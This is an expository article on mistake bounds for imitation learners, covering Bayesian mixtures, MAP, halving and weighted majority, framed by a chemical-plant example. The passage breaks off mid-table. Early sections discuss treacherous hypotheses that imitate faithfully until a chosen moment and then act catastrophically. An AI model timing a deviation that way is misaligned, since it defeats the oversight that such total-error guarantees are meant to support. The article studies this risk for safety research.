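# Cumulative Mistake Bounds for Learners That Imitate a Benign Policy

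## What a bound on total errors says, and the imitation setting

A cumulative mistake bound is a theorem that limits the total error a learning system makes, however long it runs. Many such theorems concern prediction, including an early one published in 1978 by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine induction. They also apply to imitation, in which a learner watches a trusted agent, the demonstrator, and tries to act as the demonstrator would. Researchers in AI safety took an interest in imitation because copying a careful human seems to be one of the less dangerous tasks to give a powerful system, and because, unusually, they can prove theorems about it.

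Suppose an automated assistant takes over the control desk of a chemical plant from a careful operator. It runs for a million steps, and someone has proved that it will deviate from what the operator would have done on at most 100 of them, or one in 10,000. At most steps a deviation is harmless, such as opening a valve a few seconds late. But at one step the pressure is at its limit, and opening the wrong valve would destroy the plant. The theorem holds even if the assistant is certain to deviate at exactly that step. The chance of a deviation there would be 1 in 10,000 if 100 deviations fell at random, but the theorem doesn't assume that they do.

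A bound on total errors may not ensure safety when a single error can be ruinous. In *Handling adversarial errors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2016) notes that in many contexts one can prove that a learner won't make too many mistakes in total, but it is hard to say much about when they occur. They could occur at the worst moment, because a learner that considers many hypotheses may include a treacherous one, which agrees with the demonstrator until a chosen moment and then proposes something harmful. The question is whether anyone can establish when errors will occur, or make their timing unimportant, and what trade-offs either would involve.

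### The learner and its hypotheses

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) places very few restrictions on the problem. At each step, somebody picks an action and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that takes a history and gives a probability to each possible action. A policy can be complex, and the behavior it produces can change over time. For example, an operator who grows more cautious after a near miss still has one policy, because the near miss is part of the history. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed many independent episodes, like a driving agent that gets a new car every time it crashes. In this setting, as in the plant, nothing restarts.

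A hypothesis is one candidate for the demonstrator's policy. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each a positive prior weight, so that the weights sum to 1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that action, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the operator either vents or waits when a gauge rises, and the learner has three hypotheses about how often she vents. She then vents at two rises in a row.

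| Hypothesis | Chance of venting | Prior weight | After one vent | After two vents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Relaxed | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

For the first update, the products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. They sum to 0.46, and dividing each by 0.46 gives the fourth column.

The learner still has to turn weights into a prediction. A Bayesian mixture averages all the hypotheses by their current weight, so it puts the chance of venting at 0.46 before any observations, 0.63 after one vent and 0.72 after two. A MAP (maximum a posteriori) learner uses only the heaviest hypothesis, so its predictions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. If the operator is the cautious type, the MAP learner is now exactly right and the mixture is still off by 0.18. But an undecided operator has a one in four chance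 of venting twice in a row, and in that case the MAP learner is off by 0.4 and the mixture by 0.22. The choice of learner has a large effect on bounds on total error. If w is the prior weight of the true policy, bounds for the mixture tend to grow with the logarithm of 1/w, as Cohen and colleagues note, and those for MAP with 1/w itself.

All of this assumes realizability, meaning that the true policy is on the list with a weight above zero. The assumption matters because Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplying them, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the operator does. A larger list is more likely to include the true policy, but the weights have to sum to 1, so every extra hypothesis takes weight from the others. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, therefore recommend the smallest class that still contains the truth.

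That advice is sound for a biased coin but hard to follow when the demonstrator is a person. Theorists usually list every computer program that computes a policy, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. If describing the operator takes ten more bits than hoped, w falls by a factor of about a thousand. Even this list contains the operator only if some program matches her exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption is infeasible in many real contexts, because a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the demonstrator.

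### Measuring a deviation

When a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same circumstances, deviations are easy to count. A demonstrator who vents nine times in ten is harder to score against, because even a perfect imitator will sometimes wait on an occasion when she would have vented. So the comparison has to be between probabilities. A common yardstick is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from one distribution, P, to another, Q:

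$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

The order of P and Q matters, and for safety it matters a lot. Take two actions, the right valve and the wrong valve. The operator picks the wrong one once in a million times, the learner once in a hundred. With the operator as P, the sum is

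0.999999 × ln(0.999999/0.99) + 0.000001 × ln(0.000001/0.01) ≈ 0.010 nats.

With the learner as P it is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) ≈ 0.082 nats,

about eight times as much. If the operator never picks the wrong valve at all, the first figure stays at 0.010 and the second becomes infinite. The first order takes its average over what the operator does, and she hardly ever touches the wrong valve, so the learner's habit of touching it barely registers. The second takes its average over what the learner does.

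Anyone worried about the plant would want a bound in the second order, but the standard bounds for mixtures are in the first. Cohen and colleagues obtain a bound in the second order for a learner that sometimes lets the demonstrator decide. They interpret it as ruling out events that only the imitator would cause, while allowing events that only the demonstrator would cause.

When the demonstrator is random, an unlikely run of early observations can mislead any learner, so the theorems usually bound either the expected total number of errors or, with high probability, the total itself.

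### Total, average and every step

If $\varepsilon_t$ is the error at step t, by whatever measure, then a bound on the sum has the form $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots\le C$, with C fixed in advance. A bound on the average only requires that $(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_T)/T$ go to zero as the number of steps T grows. A bound at every step has the form $\varepsilon_t\le f(t)$ for each t.

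A guarantee about the average error is the weakest. A learner that makes a full-sized error at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has made 1,000 errors after a million steps and 10,000 after a hundred million, so it never stops making errors even though its error rate approaches zero. Much of the theory of regret (the learner's total loss minus that of the best hypothesis in hindsight) provides this kind of guarantee, in the form of proofs that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that an algorithm with small regret may still perform as badly as possible infinitely often. The same arithmetic applies in their setting, reinforcement learning, where the learner pursues reward instead of copying anyone and an error is a shortfall in reward.

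A bound on the total error rules out infinitely many full-sized errors, but it doesn't give a useful bound on the error at every step, as a ten-step example shows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both learners satisfy "the total never exceeds 1", and both average 0.1. Only learner A also satisfies "the error at step t is at most 1/t", and it barely does so at step 5. It was a little unreliable while it was new. Learner B made no errors until step 10, when it violated this bound by opening the wrong valve.

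Dann and colleagues use drug treatment to illustrate the problem that a bound on the sum does not distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects. They propose uniform-PAC (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits the number of errors above every threshold simultaneously. Learner A has five errors above 0.1 and none above 0.5, while learner B has one above each threshold. Limits on these counts also imply a bound on the total. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the errors at a given level contribute at most that level times their number, and integrating over the levels gives the bound.

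Counting errors by threshold separates them by size but doesn't show when they occur. Moving learner B's one error from step 10 to step 1,000,000 leaves every count unchanged. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) address this gap in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. They require that, with high probability, the shortfall at every round t stay below a function of t that eventually falls. They prove that a near-optimal guarantee of this kind implies near-optimal cumulative guarantees, and that the converse is false.

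A ceiling at every step does not guarantee a small total, though. In the worst case for their problem, where the learner must find out by trial which options give high rewards, no algorithm can make the ceiling fall faster than about $1/\sqrt{t}$, which sums to roughly 2,000 over a million steps. The plant's owner wants a ceiling that is low at every step. If the chance of deviation were at most 1 in 10,000 at each step, the expected total would be at most 100, as in the original theorem, and the chance of deviation at the one critical step would also be at most 1 in 10,000.

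The bound of 100 counts only mistakes the learner finds out about. Christiano stresses in his post that these bounds require continuing feedback. If developers train a system for a month, then freeze and release it, they have no guarantee without strong assumptions about the training data, and the system may make the same mistake over and over. Christiano calculates that if someone reviews a random 1% of decisions, each counted mistake represents 100 bad decisions in expectation, 99 of which nobody catches. A bound of 100 mistakes for the assistant at the plant would then allow about 10,000 bad decisions.

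### What "benign" assumes

This bears on safety only if the demonstrator is safe to copy. A benign demonstrator is one who would almost never cause the catastrophe in question. A benign operator would practically never open that valve, so a learner that opens it is deviating from the operator, and the theorem limits deviations.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the premise on the largest scale. It argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitation learner that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, whereas an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well. The premise is about as solid as such premises get, though it is weaker for chemical plants, which human operators have wrecked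 before. The argument is weakest in its use of the word "well". Learner B in the table imitated perfectly nine times out of ten, and if its error had come at step 1,000,000, it would have imitated perfectly 999,999 times. Measured by total or average error, that is superb imitation, even if the one error is catastrophic. Cohen and Hutter consider arguments that something inside the learner might time its mistakes, and reject them as implausible. But that rejection rests on a claim about which hypotheses carry weight, which a bound on total errors does not establish.

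Even if an operator "almost never" causes a disaster at any one step, the risk also accumulates over a long run. If the chance is one in a billion at each step, the chance of a disaster over a million steps is about one in a thousand. If it is one in a million at each step, which is too low to notice in a short period of observation, the chance over the whole run is 63%, both for the operator and for a perfect copy.

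The premise covers only the situations that the operator herself would get into. One wrong action by the learner can put the plant in a state she would never have allowed, where her habits are a poor guide to what is safe. Cohen and colleagues therefore state their aim in terms of events over the whole run. An event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout should stay unlikely with the imitator in her place.

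## 1978–2013: the total error of a Bayesian mixture

A learner that predicts with a Bayesian mixture has an expected total error of at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true policy. KL divergence measures the error at each step, and the bound holds however long the run is. If the learner gives the operator's true policy a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 6.9 nats, and a weight of 1 in a million only doubles it.

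The theorem concerns prediction while the operator stays in control. At each step, the learner gives probabilities for her next action and then sees what she does.

### Deriving the bound

Write μ(h) for the probability that the true policy gives to a whole sequence of actions h, and ξ(h) for the probability that the mixture gives it. (The learner also sees gauge readings, but every hypothesis takes those as given, so they drop out of the comparison.) The mixture is a weighted sum over all hypotheses ν. No term in the sum is negative, so removing every term except the true policy's can't make it larger:

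$$\xi(h)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h)\;\ge\; w\,\mu(h)$$

Theorists call this property dominance. In the earlier example, the cautious operator has a prior weight of 0.2 and vents twice in a row with probability 0.81. The mixture gives two vents a probability of 0.29, which is above the lower bound of 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.162.

The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, both for the true policy and for the mixture. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

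$$\ln\frac{\mu(a_1\dots a_n)}{\xi(a_1\dots a_n)}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\mu(a_t\mid a_1\dots a_{t-1})}{\xi(a_t\mid a_1\dots a_{t-1})}$$

Now average over what the operator might do. The average of the term for step t, given the history so far, is exactly the KL divergence from the true policy to the mixture at that step. Call it $d_t$. The expected sum of the $d_t$ is therefore the expected value of the left-hand side, and by dominance the ratio inside that logarithm never exceeds 1/w:

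$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t=\mathbb{E}\,\ln\frac{\mu(a_1\dots a_n)}{\xi(a_1\dots a_n)}\;\le\;\ln\frac1w$$

Since n doesn't appear on the right, the bound also holds for the infinite sum.

For the cautious operator, the total expected error is at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats. When the gauge first rises, the mixture gives venting a probability of 0.46, while the true probability is 0.9, so the expected error is 0.44 nats. At the second rise, it is 0.19 nats if she vented the first time and 0.75 if she waited. She vents nine times in ten, so the average for the second rise is 0.25 nats. The expected total over both steps is 0.68 nats, and comparing the probability distributions over whole two-step histories gives the same number.

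### What the proof assumes

The proof allows dependent steps, changes in the operator's habits, and an infinite list of hypotheses. It does need realizability, because with w = 0 dominance holds trivially and ln(1/w) is infinite. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, call this assumption essential in general, but note that predictions can still be good if some hypothesis is close enough to the truth.

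How close the best hypothesis on the list must be to the truth depends on the length of the run. Suppose that hypothesis has the operator venting 90% of the time and the real figure is 91%. The same derivation then gives a limit of ln(1/w) for that hypothesis plus 0.00057 nats per step. The extra term adds 573 nats over a million steps, and the total grows without limit as the run continues.

One could fix this by including every venting rate between 0 and 1, though each rate would then have only a density, not a positive weight. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a bound for this case that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is slow enough that few people would mind. With a uniform density and a true rate of 0.9, the bound is about 7 nats after a million rises of the gauge and 2.3 nats more after a hundred million.

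The learner also has to see the operator's true action after every step. The mixture's prediction at step t depends on all the operator's earlier actions, and without that information the weights stop changing, as in Christiano's example of a system that its developers freeze and release.

### Squared differences, and a prior weight of 2^-100

A nat of KL divergence is not an easy thing to picture. With two possible actions, let y be the true probability of one of them and z the probability that the mixture gives it. A standard inequality relates their squared difference to $d_t$, the KL divergence at that step:

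$$2(y-z)^2\;\le\;d_t$$

So the expected sum of the squared differences is at most ½ ln(1/w). The step is less obvious for more than two actions. Hutter proved it in 2001 in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. He put the actions that the mixture overrates in one group and the rest in another, and treated the groups as two actions. The squared differences, summed over all actions, are again at most the KL divergence, but without the factor of 2.

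A bound on the expected total squared error also bounds the expected number of large errors. Poland and Hutter point out that the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability for an action is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε².

If w = 2^-100, the bound on the total error is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3 nats. The expected number of steps with a difference above 0.1 is then at most 6,931. Because the measure squares differences, the limit is a hundred times larger for differences above 0.01. That limit is 693,147 steps, which is a weak guarantee for a run of a million steps.

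Much more follows if the operator is deterministic, meaning that she always does the same thing in the same circumstances. The true policy then gives her actual history a probability of 1, and by dominance the mixture gives it at least w at every point in the run. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the mixture gives to her actual action at step t. The product of all the $p_t$ is at least w, and 1 − p is never more than −ln p, so

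$$\sum_t (1-p_t)\;\le\;\sum_t -\ln p_t\;\le\;\ln\frac1w$$

The bound holds for every sequence that some hypothesis on the list predicts with certainty, not just in expectation, even if an adversary chose the sequence.

The quantity 1 − p_t is the probability that the mixture puts on wrong actions. If the learner guessed her next action by drawing at random from its own probabilities, the expected number of wrong guesses would be at most 69.3. If it instead guessed the most likely action, it could be wrong only when the true action had a probability of one half or less. Each such error at least halves the mixture's probability for the whole history. That probability starts at 1 and can't fall below 2^-100, so there are at most 100 errors in a run of any length, which is the figure from the chemical plant. The sum of 1 − p_t alone would give a limit of 138.

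No learner can improve on the bound of 100 in general. With 2^100 equally weighted hypotheses, one for each way of answering 100 yes-or-no questions, the mixture gives every answer a probability of one half, and under one of the hypotheses the learner is wrong every time. Hutter mentions a combinatorial argument for the same conclusion.

### Solomonoff's theorem

A weight like 2^-100 could come from the prior over computer programs that Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. This prior gives a policy the weight 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the policy. These weights sum to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another.

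In 1978 Solomonoff proved the bound for binary sequences with this prior. The expected sum of squared differences is at most ½ K ln 2, up to an additive constant, where K is the length in bits of the policy's shortest program. For a 100-bit program, the bound is about 35, ignoring the constant.

A hundred bits is only 12.5 bytes, though, and no one would expect to describe a plant operator in that. If the shortest program for her takes a megabyte, the budget is about 5.5 million nats. For a deterministic operator, this doesn't restrict a run of a million steps, since a learner can't make more than a million mistakes in it. The limit doesn't grow with time, but it only helps on very long runs.

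Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, argues that a better prior essentially couldn't give a smaller budget. No other prior that a short program can compute improves the bound by more than a constant, and for most policies a number of errors proportional to K is unavoidable. The constant depends on the programming language and may be large. Hutter considers 100 a reasonable size, and perhaps even 2^30, though not 2^500. A constant of 2^30 bits would add 744 million nats to the budget. No general procedure can find K, so nobody can run this learner exactly. The theorem describes an ideal, and the derivation above is useful partly because it works for any list and any weights.

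Thirty years later, Solomonoff restated the theorem in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*. He argued that because the total error doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, the errors at individual steps must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the length so far. Poland and Hutter had already warned that no such rate follows, because the errors needn't decrease steadily. They are right. For example, the squared error could be 1/k² at step 2^k for every k ≥ 1, and zero at all other steps. The total would stay below 1.65, but at step 2^20, where 1/n is about a millionth, the squared error would be 1/400.

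In the same paper, Solomonoff extends the result to questions and answers. This setting is closer to imitation, in which a learner predicts an action from a situation. He imagines asking the system about algebra until its errors are small and then switching to linguistics. We would not expect the errors to stay small after the switch. He explains that a source able to answer questions in both subjects has a longer shortest program than one that knows only algebra, so the bound on total error is larger too. When the learner imitates an operator, the bound has to account for everything she is able to do, including things she hasn't yet had occasion to do.

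### Wrong predictions and losses

A bound on squared differences doesn't limit the number of wrong predictions. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (1999) illustrates this by comparing the mixture with an informed predictor, which knows the true policy. If at step n the informed predictor errs with probability about 1/n² and the mixture with probability about 1/n, then the informed predictor's expected total number of errors is finite and the mixture's is infinite. Solomonoff's bound alone permits this, because the squared differences still have a finite sum.

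Hutter ruled it out by going back to the KL divergence, first for sequences of zeros and ones and then, in 2001, for any finite set of symbols. Let $E_\mu$ be the expected number of errors of the informed predictor and $E_\xi$ that of the mixture, where both always predict the symbol they consider likeliest. With H for the expected sum of KL divergences, which is at most ln(1/w), the later version is

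$$E_\xi\;\le\;E_\mu+H+\sqrt{4E_\mu H+H^2}$$

If the informed predictor makes no errors, the mixture makes at most 2 ln(1/w), which was 138 in the previous calculation. If the operator vents with probability 0.9 at each rise, even the informed predictor is wrong at one rise in ten. Over 100,000 rises it makes 10,000 errors, and with w = 2^-100 the mixture makes at most 1,736 more, an excess of 17%. Over ten million rises the excess is at most 1.7%. The number of extra errors can keep growing as long as the informed predictor keeps making errors, so this guarantee is weaker than the one on KL divergence. It also matters less for imitation, because an imitator should match the operator's probabilities and doesn't need to guess what she will do.

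Errors differ in how much they matter, and Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, extended the results to arbitrary loss functions. A neat version appears in his 2007 paper. Suppose that every prediction brings a loss between 0 and 1, and that each predictor chooses whatever minimizes its expected loss. Let $L_\xi$ and $L_\mu$ be the expected total losses of the mixture and the informed predictor. Then

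$$\sqrt{L_\xi}\;\le\;\sqrt{L_\mu}+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1w}$$

When w = 2^-100, the last term is about 11.8. The mixture's loss is then at most 474 if the informed loss is 100, and at most 138.6 if the informed loss is zero.

This is less useful for weighting catastrophes than it looks, because losses have to lie between 0 and 1, so the worst possible outcome sets the unit. If the worst outcome is the destruction of the plant, a limit of 138.6 permits the loss of 138 plants. If a late valve counts for a millionth of that, the same limit permits 138.6 million late valves. The theorem is correct in both cases, but the limit is far too loose to reassure the plant's owner.

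### Learners that follow one hypothesis

A MAP learner, which follows only the heaviest hypothesis, has a much worse guarantee. Poland and Hutter study it as minimum description length (MDL). MDL chooses the hypothesis that minimizes the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to state the data given that hypothesis. If a description's length is the negative logarithm of a probability, MDL and MAP choose the same hypothesis.

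An example adapted from their paper shows how a MAP learner can err repeatedly. The operator always waits. The learner has 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses. One is true, and each of the other 999 predicts that she will wait until a certain step, different for each hypothesis, and vent from then on. Since the hypotheses are tied, a MAP learner with bad luck follows the one that predicts she will start venting now. She waits, so the learner discards that hypothesis, moves to the next one and is wrong again. It can make 999 errors in a row this way.

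The mixture spreads its probability over all the hypotheses that are still possible. It gives venting a probability of 1/1,000 at the first step and 1/999 at the second, rising to 1/2 at step 999. These probabilities sum to 6.49, just under the bound of ln 1,000 (6.91).

When all the hypotheses are deterministic, the MAP learner makes at most 1/w − 1 errors, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis, because each error removes a hypothesis at least as heavy as the true one and the weights sum to 1. For w = 2^-100, this bound is about 1.3 × 10^30 errors, compared with 100 for the mixture. The proofs are harder when the demonstrator is random, but the bound is still of order 1/w. Poland and Hutter show that the MAP learner's expected sum of squared differences is at most 21/w.

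The MAP learner has no finite bound on KL divergence. Suppose a coin is either fair or always lands tails, with equal prior weights. The coin is fair, and the first toss is tails. The MAP learner then follows the hypothesis "always tails" and gives heads a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. After the same toss, the mixture gives heads a probability of 1/6.

Poland and Hutter prove that the 1/w bounds are tight up to a constant, even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. The total error in their coin example is large because a tiny error persists for an enormous number of steps, which they consider tolerable in practice. They don't consider it tolerable for the error to stay large for about 1/w steps, as it does in the example of the waiting operator. They also note that the bounds can be exponentially smaller when the hypotheses and weights meet certain regularity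 conditions.

The difference between the bounds matters for the predictors people build in practice. According to Poland and Hutter, fitting a neural network with a penalty on complexity, and then predicting with that one network, is roughly MDL. The logarithmic bound applies to a learner that predicts with a mixture of all the hypotheses, which takes much more computation.

### Expectation and bad luck

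For a random demonstrator, ln(1/w) limits only the expected total error, and the actual total can be higher. By Markov's inequality, which gives a crude limit, a nonnegative quantity has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 times its expected value. For w = 2^-100, the total therefore has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 6,931 nats.

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, prove something sharper. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total KL divergence over the whole infinite run is at most

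$$e\cdot\ln\frac6\delta\cdot\left(\ln\frac2\delta+\ln\frac1w\right)$$

They also cite a 2007 bound by Hutter and Andrei Muchnik on a different measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance. This is the sum of $(\sqrt{\mu}-\sqrt{\xi})^2$ over the possible actions, where μ and ξ are the two probabilities of each action. It never exceeds the KL divergence, and with probability at least 1 − δ its total is at most ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ). The limits for w = 2^-100 are as follows.

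| Chance of a higher total | KL divergence, by Markov's inequality | KL divergence, Lattimore and colleagues | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6,931 | 1,297 | 78.5 |
| 1 in a million | 69 million | 3,556 | 96.9 |

The proof of the 2013 bound reuses the bound on the expected error. After any history, the mixture is still a Bayesian mixture with its current weights as the prior, so the earlier bound applies again from that point. Lattimore and colleagues start a new count of the error whenever the current count passes e (about 2.72) times the bound on its expectation. By Markov's inequality, each count has at most a 1/e chance of doing so, and the probability of many restarts therefore falls exponentially with their number. The true policy's weight is also unlikely ever to fall far below w, so later bounds are unlikely to be much larger than the first.

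The gap between the last two columns is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the operator chooses between venting and waiting at random, and the learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that she chooses at random and that she always vents. The budget is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. She has about a one in a million chance of venting at all of the first 20 rises. If she does, the mixture then gives waiting a probability of about 1 in 2 million, when the true probability is one half, and the KL divergence at the next step alone is 6.6 nats. The total through that step is over 65 nats, more than 90 times the budget. Squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2 at any step, so the same run of bad luck adds far less to its total. Researchers often use KL divergence to bound the gap between two sets of probabilities, but Lattimore and colleagues point out that using Hellinger distance can give a stronger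 result when the guarantee has to hold with high probability.

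## 1988–2008: mistake bounds against an adversary, and learners that may say "I don't know"

A random operator can have an unlucky run, so the bounds on a Bayesian mixture that imitates her hold only in expectation or with high probability. Another branch of learning theory assumes that the operator is deterministic and that an adversary who knows how the learner works picks every situation the operator faces. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, set out the model that researchers still use and traced it to work by Barzdin and Freivalds in 1972.

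At each step, the learner sees a situation, predicts one of two actions and then finds out whether it was right. The adversary can choose the operator's actions as it goes, as long as at least one hypothesis on the learner's list is consistent with all of them. A mistake bound is a limit on the number of wrong predictions that holds against every such adversary.

### Halving the list

A simple learner keeps every hypothesis that has been right so far and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. When the prediction is wrong, the majority was wrong, so at least half of the list disappears. A list of N hypotheses therefore has at most N/2^M left after M mistakes. The true policy never leaves the list, so N/2^M is at least 1, and

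$$M\le\log_2 N$$

With 1,024 hypotheses the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, and with a million at most 19. Littlestone calls this method the halving algorithm. He points out that the proof still works if the learner removes hypotheses only after a mistake, so it needs feedback only when it is wrong.

If the hypotheses have unequal prior weights, the learner can take a weighted majority vote instead of counting hypotheses equally. This is the same learner as the Bayesian mixture that always guesses the likeliest action, so the limit is again log₂(1/w). The list of hypotheses can also be infinite. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, consider giving the i-th hypothesis a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), which makes the weights sum to 1. If the true policy is the thousandth on the list, the limit is 19 mistakes.

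Halving takes a lot of computation because the learner has to consult every remaining hypothesis at every step. Suppose a plant has 1,000 alarms, and the operator vents whenever any of three particular alarms is on. Halving would make at most 27 mistakes, but it would have to keep track of about 166 million possible trios. Littlestone's main result is Winnow, a method that takes less computation. It stores one weight per alarm and predicts a vent when the weights of the active alarms add up to more than a threshold. If it fails to predict a vent, it doubles the active alarms' weights, and if it predicts a vent that doesn't happen, it sets them to zero. In this example it makes at most 61 mistakes.

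### The exact number of mistakes

For some lists, log₂ N is far too high a bound. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 alarm codes makes the operator vent, and the learner doesn't know which. It can predict waiting every time until it is wrong, and that one mistake reveals the code.

Littlestone found the exact number of mistakes an adversary can force for any finite list of hypotheses by drawing the adversary's options as a tree. Each branching point is a situation on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. One branch keeps those that predict venting, and the other keeps those that predict waiting. If every path through the tree passes k branching points and still ends with at least one hypothesis, the adversary can force k mistakes. It starts at the top, makes the operator do the opposite of whatever the learner predicts, and follows the matching branch down. Theorists now call the largest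 such k the Littlestone dimension of the list.

A learner can also keep its mistakes down to k. Before each prediction, it compares the dimension of the hypotheses that predict venting with the dimension of those that predict waiting, and it makes the prediction of the group with the higher dimension. The two groups can't both have dimension k, because joining their trees under the current situation would give a tree of depth k + 1. So each mistake leaves a list of lower dimension, and after k mistakes the remaining hypotheses all make the same predictions. Littlestone gives a list of nine hypotheses on which halving can make three mistakes and this learner never makes more than two.

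Halving is already optimal for thresholds. If the operator vents once the pressure reaches one of 1,024 possible levels, the dimension is exactly 10. If her threshold could be any real number, the dimension is infinite (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016, *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*). The adversary can always find another reading that splits the remaining thresholds, so there is no limit to the number of mistakes it can force. These thresholds can still be learned from random readings. *Online Classification with Predictions* (2024) shows that any class of hypotheses that is learnable from random examples is also learnable step by step if the upcoming situations are predictable.

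### When every hypothesis is sometimes wrong

Halving permanently removes a hypothesis after one wrong prediction. If the operator is distracted for a moment and waits when she would normally vent, halving discards the hypothesis that best describes her, and the learner may eventually have none left. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm keeps every hypothesis and gives each one a weight. It predicts the action with the greater total weight, and after a mistake it multiplies the weights of the hypotheses that were wrong by a number β between 0 and 1.

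Suppose one hypothesis has starting weight w and makes m mistakes, while the learner makes M. At each of the learner's mistakes, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most (1+β)/2 of what it was. But that one hypothesis still has a weight of at least wβ^m at the end. Comparing the two gives

$$M\;\le\;\frac{\ln(1/w)+m\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}$$

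With β = ½, the limit is about 2.41 × (log₂(1/w) + m). If the best of 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses is wrong 100 times, the learner is wrong at most 265 times.

Moving β closer to 1 brings the multiplier on m down towards 2, but no deterministic learner can get it below 2. If the two hypotheses are "always vent" and "always wait", the adversary can make the learner wrong at every step, while one of the hypotheses is right at least half the time. A learner can remove the factor of two by randomizing. It vents with probability equal to the share of weight on venting, and the adversary has to fix the operator's action before seeing the learner's random draw.

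A common version, called exponential weights, also handles errors of different sizes. If a hypothesis has loss ℓ at some step, between 0 and 1, the learner multiplies its weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η sets how fast it reacts. Let $\ell_t$ be the learner's own expected loss at step t. By a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, the total weight falls to at most $e^{-\eta\ell_t+\eta^2/8}$ of its previous value. After T steps, a hypothesis with total loss $L^*$ still has weight $we^{-\eta L^*}$, so the learner's total expected loss L satisfies

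$$L\;\le\;L^*+\frac{\ln(1/w)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The best choice of η limits the regret, L − L*, to $\sqrt{T\ln(1/w)/2}$. For 1,024 hypotheses and a million steps, this allows about 1,862 more mistakes than the best hypothesis makes. If one of the hypotheses were perfect, halving would make at most 10 mistakes. The regret bound is under 0.2% of the steps here, but it grows with T, so it doesn't limit the extra mistakes to a fixed number for runs of every length. Zhang and Chaudhuri cite a similar bound for infinite lists, with the Littlestone dimension in place of ln(1/w), up to logarithmic factors.

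A different operator may also take over partway through, and by then a hypothesis that describes her well may have lost almost all its weight. To prevent this, Littlestone and Warmuth stop cutting a weight once it falls below a small share of the total. Each change of operator then adds a number of mistakes proportional to log N, plus the mistakes made by the hypothesis that best describes the new operator.

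### The adversary picks the steps

None of these limits depends on when the mistakes happen, and the model lets the adversary choose the timing. A game with eight hypotheses, adapted from an example of Littlestone's, shows this. The operator vents when the gauge reaches her threshold, which is 1, but the learner knows only that it is a whole number from 1 to 8. The learner uses halving and predicts that she will wait if the vote is tied.

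| Gauge | Thresholds that imply venting | Thresholds that imply waiting | Learner predicts | Operator | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1–4 | 5–8 | wait | vents | 4 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 3–4 | wait | vents | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | wait | vents | 1 |

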